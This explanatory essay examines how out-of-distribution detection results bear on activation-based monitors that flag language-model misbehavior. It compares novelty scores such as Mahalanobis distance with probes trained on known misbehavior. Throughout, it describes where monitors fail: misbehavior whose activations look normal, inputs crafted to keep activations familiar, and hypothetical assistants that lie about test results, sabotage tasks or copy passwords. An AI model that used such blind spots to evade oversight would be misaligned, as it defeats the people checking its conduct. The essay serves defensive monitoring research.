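# What Out-of-Distribution Detection Research Teaches About Activation-Based Misbehavior Monitors

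## Activations, monitors and out-of-distribution detection

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing inputs that come from a different source than the data a machine-learning system was trained on. Most research on it uses image classifiers. For example, a program trained to sort photographs of animals should flag a photograph of a car. An activation monitor is a program that computes a score from a neural network's internal numbers, called activations, and uses the score to raise alarms. Some activation monitors check a language model for misbehavior, such as lying to a user, sabotaging a task or obeying a hidden trigger, by measuring how far its activations are from a stored collection of normal examples. Image researchers have been testing largely the same distance measures for years, so their results are relevant to how much anyone should trust such a monitor.

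### From tokens to activations

A language model assigns a probability to each token, a word or fragment of a word, that could come next in a text. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this computation for the transformer, the design behind most current models. Each token first becomes a vector, a list of numbers looked up in a table, which then passes through a stack of layers. In every layer, an attention block gathers information from the token's own position and earlier ones and adds the result to the vector. A feed-forward block then processes each position separately and adds its own result. The vector at each position is therefore a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts the final vector into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary.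 The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

Activations are the vectors a model computes as it processes its input. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token position at each layer, so a conversation of 1,000 tokens produces about 131 million numbers in the residual stream alone. A monitor has to use a subset of them. The last position is a natural choice because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last has access to the whole input.

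### What a monitor does with them

A probe is a small classifier, sometimes just a weighted sum of activations, trained on labeled examples of good and bad behavior. A guard model is a second language model trained to label conversations safe or unsafe from their text. *Activation Monitoring* compares the two and finds that simple probes are competitive with strong text classifiers while using less compute. The two kinds of monitor also made uncorrelated errors, which is a reason to run both.

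Probes and guard models normally need examples of what they should catch, but a monitor that compares activations with a reference set needs examples of normal behavior instead. Its builder stores the model's activations on these examples, and the monitor scores each new case by how far its activations are from the stored ones. This is called novelty detection because the monitor flags inputs that are unlike the reference set. A typical probe does known-misbehavior detection, flagging inputs that resemble labeled examples of misbehavior.

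The comparison with the reference set can be parametric or nonparametric. A parametric monitor assumes that normal activations form a simple shape, usually a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions), and stores only the numbers that describe that shape. A nonparametric monitor stores the examples themselves. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried both kinds in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Their parametric monitor computed the mean and covariance of the activations in each layer and then took the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the mean with each direction scaled by how much normal data vary along it. Their nonparametric monitor used the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares how sparse a point's neighborhood is with how sparse its neighbors' neighborhoods are. The simplest nonparametric score is the k-nearest-neighbor (kNN) distance,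 which is the distance from the new point to its k-th closest stored example.

A Gaussian summary is compact, but it misleads if the data are not normally distributed. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on the internal features of an image classifier and found that the features of each class were not normally distributed. Nonparametric scores do not assume a normal distribution, but they require storing and searching the examples.

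### What counts as out of distribution

In-distribution data come from the same distribution as the reference or training data, and OOD data do not, but this does not specify how different the distributions must be. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) noted in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for image detectors, that earlier papers had not defined this, and they proposed a strict definition. A distribution is OOD relative to a reference if one can find a region that holds as close to all of its probability, and as close to none of the reference's, as one likes. Images of cars meet this definition relative to a dataset of animals. It is much less clear that a language model's misbehavior would meet it when the misbehavior occurs in ordinary English during ordinary tasks.

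*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic shift and covariate shift as separate axes of distribution shift. Semantic shift introduces new kinds of content, as when a vision system is shown a bicycle after training on images that contained none. Covariate shift changes the appearance of the content but keeps its meaning, as when a system trained on daytime images is used at night. For a language model, a benign coding question in Portuguese would be covariate shift if the reference set held only English ones. A request to switch off an audit log would be semantic shift if nothing in the set resembled it.

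Most OOD researchers want a detector to flag only semantic shift. As Zhang and colleagues put it, a blurry dog is still a dog, and the classifier should still recognize it. Yang, Zhou and colleagues' survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) allows exceptions for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where it may be better for a model to reject anything that departs from its training data. The distinction matters for monitors because a distance between activations can grow whether or not the shift is semantic, so a misbehavior monitor that relies on distance could raise a false alarm on the Portuguese coding question.

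Benchmarks also separate near OOD from far OOD. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, birds and trucks. Its near-OOD test sets contain photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, while its far-OOD sets contain digits, textures and scenery. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), describes near OOD as semantic shift alone and far OOD as semantic shift plus an obvious change of style, so a good far-OOD result may depend heavily on the change of style. The near and far labels are not assigned entirely consistently. For ImageNet, which has a thousand varied classes, Zhang and colleagues could not sort the test sets by meaning, so they sorted them by how difficult they were for detectors.

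Much of the misbehavior worth catching is probably near-OOD. The users, topics and format stay the same, and only the model's behavior differs.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

All of these methods reduce a case to one number, the score, and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose a monitor scores ten conversations, with higher meaning less familiar. The five benign ones get 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8. The five in which the model misbehaved get 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10. Recall is the share of misbehaving cases that the monitor flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of benign cases that it flags. Both depend on the threshold:

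| Threshold | Misbehaving cases flagged | Recall | Benign cases flagged | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 4, 6, 7, 9, 10 | 100% | 5, 8 | 40% |
| 5.5 | 6, 7, 9, 10 | 80% | 8 | 20% |
| 8.5 | 9, 10 | 40% | none | 0% |

AUROC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false alarm rate, and it summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) gives a more useful interpretation, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Here, the misbehaving conversation scores higher than the benign one in 21 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.84. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

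Accuracy would be a poor substitute for AUROC. If one conversation in a thousand involves misbehavior, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99.9% of the time. But AUROC can mislead too, because it includes thresholds that produce too many false alarms to be usable. If one strange but harmless conversation raised the highest benign score in the example from 8 to 11, AUROC would fall from 0.84 to 0.76, while the recall available without any false alarms would fall from 40% to zero.

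OOD papers therefore often add a figure at a fixed operating point, FPR95, whose name is confusing to anyone who thinks in alarms. In many of these papers the "positive" class is the normal data. A false positive is then an OOD input that the detector accepted as normal, which the operator of a monitor would call a miss. Sun and colleagues use this convention: they set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of normal inputs and report the share of OOD inputs that it accepts as well. Accepting 95% of normal inputs means flagging the other 5%. FPR95 is thus the miss rate at a 5% false alarm rate, and

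recall at a 5% false alarm rate = 100% − FPR95.

An FPR95 of 55% means 45% recall. Sun and colleagues measured a similar result using kNN distance on a conventionally trained ImageNet classifier, with an average FPR95 of 54.68% over four OOD datasets. The detector missed more than half of the OOD images while flagging one normal image in twenty. Its average AUROC was 0.84, the same as in the toy example, and that figure alone would make the detector look considerably better.

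The conversion works only when normal data are the positive class. Zhang and colleagues define OOD inputs as positive, so their similarly named FPR@95 is the false alarm rate at 95% recall.

### From softmax confidence to unusual mechanisms

Modern work on out-of-distribution detection began with the classifier's own confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the highest softmax probability as a score and treated low values as a sign of an error or a foreign input. These probabilities are unreliable at face value, and a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. But they still tended to be lower for foreign inputs than for familiar ones, enough to separate CIFAR-10 photographs from a dataset of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. The baseline did much worse on text close to the training data, with an AUROC of 0.61 for a grammatical tagger trained on newspaper articles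 and tested on blog posts. Later output scores include the energy score, which is minus the log of the sum of the exponentiated logits and is higher for less familiar inputs. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, argued that a classifier's output can be confident even about inputs far from its training data, and measured Mahalanobis distance between internal features instead. In one comparison, with CIFAR-100 as the normal data, recall at a 5% false alarm rate rose from 45.6% for an improved softmax method to 90.9%. Sun and colleagues then dropped the Gaussian assumption behind the Mahalanobis method and used nearest neighbors instead.

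The idea of flagging a language model's unusual internal behavior without knowing its cause arose separately in AI alignment. Paul Christiano described it in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge. In his example, cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show. The model may predict the same picture of a safe diamond either because the diamond will be safe or because a thief will tamper with the cameras. Christiano proposed finding the explanation for the model's predictions in cases where the diamond does stay put, then checking whether each new prediction arises for that "normal reason". This would not require listing the ways of tampering in advance. He hoped the method might also expose a model that behaves honestly in training for strategic reasons and later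 acts against its operators. ARC did not yet have the formal account of "explanation" it was looking for, and many experimenters have used distances between activations instead. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) defines the current task as deciding whether a new output came from mechanisms absent from a trusted set of inputs on which the model is known to behave normally. Researchers mostly practice on backdoors, which are hidden triggers they plant in a model themselves, because models that deceive of their own accord are hard to obtain.

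### The assumption underneath

Replacing explanations with distances requires assuming that anomalous examples produce internal behavior that is a statistical outlier relative to normal behavior. Johnston and colleagues state this explicitly as a hypothesis. Keenan and colleagues find the same assumption throughout activation-based methods and consider it a weakness, because an attacker can craft inputs that trigger harmful behavior while keeping the activations similar to normal ones.

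A distance-based monitor could also fail without an attacker. ARC wanted to detect outliers in how the model handles an input, and a model can handle an innocuous input anomalously or a bizarre one normally. Activations reflect both the text and what the model is doing with it, and a plain distance measure does not separate the two. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes a related criticism of image detectors. Training a classifier only to tell cats from dogs does not require it to learn what distinguishes an airplane from either, so the airplane's features may land among familiar ones. Being far away in feature space is therefore a different property from coming from another distribution, though the two often go together.

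A misbehavior monitor must also distinguish misbehavior from everything else that comes from another distribution. It can work only if misbehavior looks unfamiliar inside the model, and more unfamiliar than the harmless new users, topics and formats that appear every day.

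## Deciding whether to look for the unfamiliar or for known misbehavior

Familiar and unfamiliar cases can each be acceptable or bad, so a monitor will meet four kinds of case. For example, the operator of a coding assistant might have a reference set of several thousand ordinary sessions and a probe trained on labeled sessions in which the assistant lied about test results.

| Case | Example | Novelty detector | Known-misbehavior detector |
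|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, benign | The assistant fixes a bug in a web form | Correctly silent | Correctly silent |
| Familiar, bad | The assistant reports that the tests passed when it never ran them, in the usual wording of an honest report | Misses it | Catches it, because the labeled examples include such lies |
| Unfamiliar, benign | A bank wants help with a payroll program in COBOL, a language from 1959 | Raises a false alarm | Probably silent, though nobody has tested it on such sessions |
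| Unfamiliar, bad | The assistant uses a newly installed tool to copy passwords to an outside server | Catches it | Probably misses it, because no labeled example resembles it |

An input can be both unfamiliar and an example of known misbehavior. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, open with a long and bizarre role-play. They look nothing like normal traffic and also appear in collections of labeled attacks, so a detector for either could catch them.

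Novelty detection struggles with the cases in the second and third rows, and both occur in practice. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, built a monitor that measures how unusually a model's activations change from layer to layer, compared with clean examples. They tested it on prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that the model is processing. The monitor flagged every case of malicious code hidden in an email, but on Llama-3-8B, a small open model, it flagged only 43% of cases where the code was hidden in a question about code, where code is ordinary. On the same model, it flagged only 27% of plainly worded harmful requests, while its false alarm rate in the jailbreak tests was 13–22%. On the largest model they tried, the 43% and 27% detection rates rose to 100% and 92%, so what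 counts as familiar depends on the model as well as the traffic.

For the third row, *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) offers an extreme case from computer security. It describes a language model that is trained only on benign system logs and flags entries it assigns low probability. On one test split, the model's AUROC fell below 0.5, meaning it ranked attacks as more normal than harmless activity. That split contained a large volume of benign log patterns that appeared nowhere else.

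*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) reports how often a robotics model succeeded and failed on both familiar and unfamiliar images. The model, which controls a simulated robot arm from camera images, completed 57 of 100 episodes with normal images and 17 of 100 with a black rectangle over part of the image. A detector that recognized the rectangle perfectly and responded to nothing else would have caught 83 of the 126 failures and flagged 17 of the 74 successes. Measuring unfamiliarity better could not fix either number, because the other 43 failures occurred with normal images and the 17 flagged successes occurred with the rectangle present.

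### Why unfamiliarity is the wrong quantity

Suppose an operator can tolerate false alarms on 1% of benign sessions. That 1% works like a budget. To flag a small region of activation space, the operator pays the share of benign sessions that fall in it, which depends on the density p(x | normal). In return the operator catches the share of misbehaving sessions that fall in it, which depends on p(x | bad). The most recall for the budget comes from flagging regions in order of return per unit of cost,

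p(x | bad) / p(x | normal),

until the 1% runs out. This quantity is the likelihood ratio. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no other test does better at the same false alarm rate. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applies their lemma to OOD detection and concludes that the ratio gives the highest recall at every false alarm rate, and therefore the highest AUROC as well.

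Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, reach the same score through Bayes' rule. If a share α of all sessions is bad and LR is the likelihood ratio, then

P(bad | x) = 1 / (1 + (1 − α) / (α · LR)).

The base rate α affects how worried the operator should be about a given session, but not which of two sessions is more suspicious, because the probability always rises with the ratio.

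A novelty detector estimates only the denominator, the density of benign sessions. For example, two equally large regions of activation space might hold different mixes of sessions. The first holds 0.1% of benign sessions and 0.1% of bad ones, perhaps because both kinds occasionally involve an obscure programming language. The second holds 1% of benign sessions and 30% of bad ones. The novelty detector flags the first region before the second because it holds a tenth as many benign sessions, but this catches only 0.1% of the misbehavior. Flagging the second region would use the whole 1% false-positive budget and catch 30% of the misbehavior.

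Li and colleagues give a simpler example with one dimension. Normal data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD data follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. A detector models the normal data with a Gaussian whose mean μ is adjustable, and flags points with low density under that model. Setting μ = 0 describes the normal data best, but the resulting detector flags both large and small values. The likelihood ratio of OOD to normal data is exp(2x − 2), which increases with x, so the best detector flags only large values. At a 5% false alarm rate, the detector with μ = 0 flags points below −1.96 or above 1.96 and catches about 52% of the OOD points. A detector that flags only large values can lower its threshold to 1.645 and catch 64%. The AUROC is 0.86 for the first detector and 0.92 for the second.

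Oddly, detection keeps improving as μ moves left without limit, even though the model describes normal data less and less accurately. Li and colleagues found a related conflict in generative models trained on photographs of faces and tested on CIFAR-10. The models that described faces better were not consistently better at detecting the CIFAR-10 images. So improving a model of normal activations may well make the monitor worse, and a builder could not discover this from data on normal behavior alone.

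A density score can also rank OOD data as more normal than the normal data. Zhang and Wischik consider OOD data with the same mean as the normal data but a much smaller spread, so its points sit in the densest part of the normal distribution. With a tenth of the spread, the AUROC would be about 0.06. They cite an explanation of this kind for a well-known failure in image research, in which models trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher density to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. A misbehaving language model whose activations were unusually close to average would pose the same problem.

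If p(x | bad) is the same everywhere, the ratio p(x | bad) / p(x | normal) depends only on p(x | normal), so ranking inputs by low density is optimal. Zhang and Wischik trace this assumption to Christopher Bishop's 1994 work on novelty detection. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defends density on these grounds, showing that density gives the best possible AUROC in any representation where the OOD data are uniform.

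This is a fair defense of the principle, but it's hard to see how someone building a misbehavior monitor would establish the premise. Whether a distribution is uniform depends on the coordinates. Li and colleagues point out that stretching or bending the activation space changes p(x | normal) but not the ratio. The level of detail also matters. They imagine a collection of photographs with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that tracks the frequency of each breed would typically rate a dog as 100 times more unusual than a cat, which doesn't help someone looking for other species.

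### The price of not knowing the direction

A calculation gives a rough idea of how much recall an operator loses by not knowing what misbehavior looks like. Suppose a monitor reads 100 independent directions in activation space, each scaled so that normal data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The natural novelty score is the sum of the 100 squared values, which in this setting is the squared Mahalanobis distance. If the data are Gaussian, the sum averages 100 on normal cases and exceeds about 136 on 1% of them, so a threshold of 136 gives a 1% false alarm rate.

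Suppose misbehavior moves the mean by 3.16 standard deviations in one direction and changes nothing else. The average score rises by 3.16², or about 10, to 110. This is still far below the threshold of 136, so the monitor catches about 1 case in 20. At the same false alarm rate, a one-sided test along that direction has a threshold of 2.33 standard deviations. Misbehaving cases average 3.16, so the test catches about 80% of them. The summed score would need a shift of about 7.3 standard deviations to catch as many.

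The sum does badly because the 99 irrelevant directions add noise. The residual stream in the model described earlier has 4,096 dimensions. With that many independent directions, the sum would catch only about 1.3% of the same misbehavior, barely more than its false alarm rate. Directions in a real model are correlated, so the effective number is smaller, but the irrelevant ones still add noise.

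The comparison reverses when the test looks in the wrong place:

| Misbehavior | Recall of the sum | Recall of the one-sided test |
|---|---|---|
| 3.16 standard deviations along the tested direction | about 1 in 20 | 80% |
| 3.16 standard deviations along another direction | about 1 in 20 | 1% |
| 8 standard deviations along another direction | about 91% | 1% |
| 3.16 standard deviations opposite to the tested direction | about 1 in 20 | almost none |

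In the second and third rows, the one-sided test does no better than raising alarms at random, however large the displacement. The sum catches large shifts in any direction. If the size of the shift is fixed and every direction is equally likely, ranking cases by the sum is the same as ranking them by the likelihood ratio, so no other test does better. The sum's weakness comes from assuming nothing about direction.

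Partial knowledge recovers a good part of the loss. A test aimed 60 degrees away from the true direction registers half of the shift and still catches about 23%, several times as much as the sum. The sum catches more only when the error exceeds about 77 degrees. A random guess would usually be off by more than that, since two random directions in a space of 100 dimensions are usually within a few degrees of perpendicular. Knowing that misbehavior affects just one of the 100 measured directions also helps, even without knowing which. Checking each direction separately, with a threshold of about 3.89 standard deviations on either side, catches about 24%.

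Jailbreak results from Min and colleagues give some idea of how much detection performance is lost in real language models by looking for the unfamiliar rather than for known misbehavior. Min and colleagues compared their monitor with LLMScan, a classifier trained on labeled examples of each attack on each model. LLMScan's AUROC was higher by an average of 0.16 on Llama-3-8B but only 0.03 on Qwen2.5-14B, the largest of the four models. Jailbreaks are often conspicuous, though, and a novelty detector would presumably fall further behind on subtler misbehavior.

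### What examples of misbehavior buy

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) shows that an ideal classifier trained to separate normal cases from bad ones ranks cases exactly as the likelihood ratio of bad to normal does, without estimating either density separately. However, that ratio is based on the bad examples in the training data, and future misbehavior may follow a different distribution.

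Li and colleagues tested two ways of giving an image classifier such examples. One was outlier exposure, in which the classifier learns its normal classes and also learns to spread its confidence evenly across them when given an outlier. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one in the standard way and one with a separate collection of photographs as outliers. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the test sets with new kinds of content. It did not help with handwritten digits, probably because they look so unlike the photographs.

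Outlier exposure also reduced the network's accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar classes, such as blurred or noisy ones. This drawback is less of a concern for activation monitors, because outlier exposure retrains the network, while a probe reads a model's activations without changing the model. However, the dependence on the choice of outliers also applies to probes.

Their other experiment shows this dependence more clearly. They trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, plus a third class for "anything else", with cups and skyscrapers as examples. Then they tested it on the remaining classes of CIFAR-100. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which were closer to the normal classes than to the examples of "anything else". Two classes cover very little of "anything else", so the experiment is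 close to a worst case. Still, a probe trained on two kinds of sabotage has much the same problem with a third.

Results from robot controllers suggest that learned detectors can transfer partially. Mahato and Ren trained a probe on episodes with the black rectangle to recognize the moments before a failure. Its AUROC was 0.972 on failed episodes with the rectangle, but this figure is inflated because the training and test episodes shared tasks and starting positions. On failed episodes in which the camera image jittered instead, its AUROC was 0.689, which is above chance but too low for a good alarm.

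*SAFE* (2025) reports a smaller drop. It trains its detectors on successful and failed episodes from several tasks, and calls it "overly restrictive" to treat every unseen situation as a failure. For comparison, the paper also scores each case by its distance from stored successes minus its distance from stored failures, a crude stand-in for the likelihood ratio. The best of these distance scores and one of the learned detectors both averaged an AUROC of 0.81 on the training tasks. On new tasks, the distance score fell to 0.74 and the learned detector to 0.78. Training on failures from several tasks probably helped the detector learn what those failures had in common.

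All of this requires examples of misbehavior, and verified examples from language models may be scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested how well probes perform when trained on only a few. Some probes read the activations of Gemma-2-9b, a small open model, to detect spam emails. Others read the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to detect dishonest answers, in which the model, under pressure, contradicts something it has already answered correctly. The researchers trained each probe either on equal numbers of positive and negative examples or on a few positives and many negatives (up to 1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). They measured AUROC and recall at a 1% false alarm rate.

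With one to ten positive examples, the extra negatives helped on both tasks. The figures below are average gains for the five best probe designs:

| Task | Positive examples | Gain in AUROC | Gain in recall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1–10 | 0.045 | 9.3 |
| Spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | 1.5 |
| Honesty | 1–10 | 0.055 | 3.4 |
| Honesty | 50–150 | 0.007 | 4.1 |

The baseline, a balanced probe, gets only three negative examples when it has three positive ones, so the result largely shows that discarding normal data hurts detection. This makes sense in terms of the likelihood ratio, because normal examples are easy to collect and give a good estimate of the denominator, while even a few bad examples give some indication of the direction in which misbehavior differs from normal behavior.

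Tyagi and Heimersheim also used another language model to write more spam based on the real examples. Doubling the number of positive examples this way raised recall by about 10 percentage points, roughly as much as doubling the number of real ones. Adding enough synthetic spam to multiply the positives by 10 or 20 reduced performance, possibly because the probes began to learn its style. Larger models tended to need fewer positive examples, though the trend was uneven.

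This evidence does not fully support the word "reliable" in the title. When the researchers tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, training with one to ten positives and many negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 3.1 points, so the advantage did not clearly transfer. They also acknowledge that spam is an easy concept for a language model. The study gives good reason to train a probe as soon as a few verified incidents exist, but much less reason to expect that probe to catch a different kind of incident.

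### Which situation favors which detector

Network security has faced this choice for decades. A signature-based system looks for patterns from known attacks, while an anomaly-based system learns what normal traffic looks like and flags departures from it. In 2010 the security researchers Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued that machine learning is better at finding activity similar to known examples than at finding new kinds of activity. The review *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) still counts signature-based systems among the most widely deployed, citing their transparency, stability and maturity, even though attackers can evade them by disguising known attacks. Hybrids that add machine learning have appeared since the mid-2010s. The parallel with probes is imperfect because a probe can recognize a lie in wording absent from its training data, which a fixed signature cannot do, but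 a probe is much harder to inspect.

For a general-purpose assistant, detecting known misbehavior looks like the better starting point. A distance score works less well when many harmless inputs are unfamiliar and when misbehavior shifts activations only slightly. The case for detecting known misbehavior is stronger if the operator has verified incidents and expects similar ones, and Tyagi and Heimersheim's results suggest that a few incidents can be enough.

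Novelty detection is more attractive for a model that does one narrow job, such as extracting dates from invoices. Its normal behavior is stable enough to describe, and almost any large departure is worth checking, even if it turns out not to be misbehavior. Unlike a detector for known misbehavior, a novelty detector can start without any bad examples. It also has a real chance of catching a new kind of misbehavior if the activations move far from their normal range. An operator worried about both known and new misbehavior has reason to run both detectors if they can handle the extra false alarms from novelty detection.

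## Scoring with the Mahalanobis distance

Unlike straight-line distance, the Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much normal activations vary in each direction. Calculating it takes five steps:

1. Run the model on N reference examples and store one activation vector for each, a list of D numbers.
2. Average the vectors to get the mean, μ.
3. Compute the covariance matrix Σ, which is the average of (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ over the stored vectors xᵢ. This is a D × D table. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together.
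4. Invert the matrix to get Σ⁻¹.
5. Score each new vector x with d²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

The distance itself is d, but many papers use d² as the score, which ranks cases in the same order.

For example, suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have mean 0 and variances of 100 and 1. The point (10, 0) has d² = 10²/100 = 1, and the point (0, 5) has d² = 5²/1 = 25. The first point is twice as far from the mean in a straight line, but its Mahalanobis distance is 1 and the second point's is 5, because a deviation of 10 is ordinary in the first coordinate and a deviation of 5 is extreme in the second.

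The Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlations between coordinates. Suppose two coordinates have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) have the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are about 4.2 and 80, because it is much rarer for one coordinate to be high while the other is low.

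*How is BERT surprised?* (2021) fits a Gaussian to every layer of the early language model BERT. It explains that ranking cases by Mahalanobis distance is the same as ranking them by low density under the fitted Gaussian, because the negative log density is half of d² plus a constant. The score therefore has the weaknesses of density described above, and also depends on how well the Gaussian fits.

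### One Gaussian or several

Lee and colleagues worked with classifiers, so they could use the class labels. They computed a separate mean μ_c for each class c and one covariance matrix for all classes, from each example's deviation from its own class mean. The score is the distance to the nearest class:

score(x) = min over c of (x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c).

They justified this by showing that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance give class probabilities of the same form as a softmax classifier's. This makes Gaussian features plausible, but it doesn't show that a trained network has them.

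Their best-known results also rely on two additions to the formula. One changes the input image slightly in the direction that lowers its distance, which tends to separate familiar images from foreign ones. The other combines the distances from several layers in a weighted sum. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and pictures of house numbers as the OOD data, the additions made a large difference:

| Score | Recall at a 5% false alarm rate |
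|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 32.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 54.5% |
| With adjusted inputs | 92.3% |
| With several layers | 91.5% |
| With both additions | 96.4% |

The additions need tuning, and in the main experiments Lee and colleagues tuned them on images from the same OOD dataset they tested on. This produced the 90.9% recall reported earlier for CIFAR-100, which fell to 56.6% when they tuned on artificially perturbed normal images instead. Someone without examples of misbehavior to tune on should expect results closer to the lower figure. Adjusting the input is also harder with text, because a token can't change slightly the way a pixel can.

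A language model's conversations usually have no class labels, so monitors tend to fit a single Gaussian to the whole reference set. This can give misleading scores if the set has separate clusters. Suppose coding sessions lie around −10 on some direction and poetry sessions around +10, each with a standard deviation of 1. A single Gaussian has its mean at 0, so a session there gets a distance of zero even though no normal sessions lie there. With a mean for each cluster, the same session is 10 standard deviations from the nearest one. An operator who can sort normal traffic by task could use the class-based version.

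### When there are too few examples

A covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million distinct entries, but a reference set may hold only a few hundred conversations. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) notes that with fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated matrix is rank-deficient, so it has no inverse. For example, 500 vectors vary around their mean in at most 499 directions. The estimated variance is zero in the other 3,597 or more, so the formula would divide by zero.

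With only somewhat more examples than dimensions, the distance can be computed but isn't reliable. Suppose the activations are exactly Gaussian, with 100 dimensions and 200 reference examples. The average d² should be about 100. It is about 100 for the reference examples but about 204 for new benign cases, because the estimated covariance overfits the reference set. A threshold that flags 1% of the reference examples would flag about 99% of new benign cases. With ten examples per dimension, the average for new cases is only about 11% too high.

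There are three common remedies. The first is to share one covariance matrix across classes, as Lee and colleagues do, so that it is estimated from all the examples rather than separately for each class. This doesn't help a monitor with only one class.

The second is shrinkage, which replaces Σ with

(1 − λ)Σ + λvI,

where v is the average variance across coordinates, I is the identity matrix and λ is between 0 and 1. Every direction then has some variance, so the matrix has an inverse. With v = 1 and λ = 0.1, a direction with an estimated variance of zero gets a variance of 0.1, and a deviation of 1 in that direction adds 10 to the score. The statisticians Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf published a formula for choosing λ from the data in 2004. The price is that real anomalies in directions of very low variance count for less.

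The third is to keep only the activations' top principal components, the uncorrelated directions in which normal data vary most. Johnston and colleagues tried this with the Mahalanobis distance. For another score, which compared two Gaussians, they kept only the directions with nonzero variance because they had few examples relative to the number of dimensions.

Dropping components is risky if anomalies show up along directions where normal data varies little. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) found that low-variance components help detection in ordinary image classifiers, but not always in models trained to compare images by distance. They urged caution with new architectures and datasets.

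### Subtracting a background distance

The plain distance does worst on near-OOD data, which is probably the more relevant case for misbehavior. On the near-OOD test sets of the OpenOOD benchmark, *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports an average AUROC of 0.69 for the plain distance and 0.80 for the distance with an adjusted covariance matrix.

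In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) investigated the cause with CIFAR-100 as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. d² is a sum with one term for each principal component, the squared deviation in that direction divided by the variance. The OOD images had larger terms than normal images only in the 120 directions of greatest variance. The terms for the remaining directions were about the same for both kinds of image but made up a large part of the score. The same dilution appeared in the earlier 100-direction calculation, but here it occurs in a real network. This result is the reverse of what Kamoi and Kobayashi found about low-variance components, so a builder can't assume which components are safe to drop.

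Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, keeps all the directions. It fits a second Gaussian to the whole training set without regard to class and subtracts the squared distance to that background:

RMD_k(x) = MD_k(x) − MD_0(x).

Here MD_k is the squared distance to class k, MD_0 is the squared distance to the background, and the final score is the smallest RMD_k. In directions where the classes don't differ, the class Gaussian and the background Gaussian are nearly the same, so their contributions cancel. AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.81 on the CIFAR task. In a simulation where only one direction separated the OOD data, it rose from 0.83 to 1.

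The subtraction is also a likelihood ratio, with the background replacing the earlier p(x | bad). The background is a crude substitute for misbehavior because it is fitted to the same normal data, but it is broader than any one class and requires no bad examples. The method needs at least two classes, because if a single Gaussian is fitted to the whole reference set, it is identical to the background and every score is zero. A monitor builder with only one class would have to fit the background to other data, such as the model's activations on a broad sample of text.

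Ren and colleagues also tested the method on text, using BERT's features to separate requests of known types from those of unknown types. Without further training of BERT, the relative distance raised AUROC from 0.75 to 0.92. After they trained BERT to classify the known requests, both distances scored about 0.98. They conjecture that this training removes features irrelevant to the task, leaving little for the background to cancel. A general-purpose language model probably keeps many irrelevant features, so the relative version is worth trying in a monitor.

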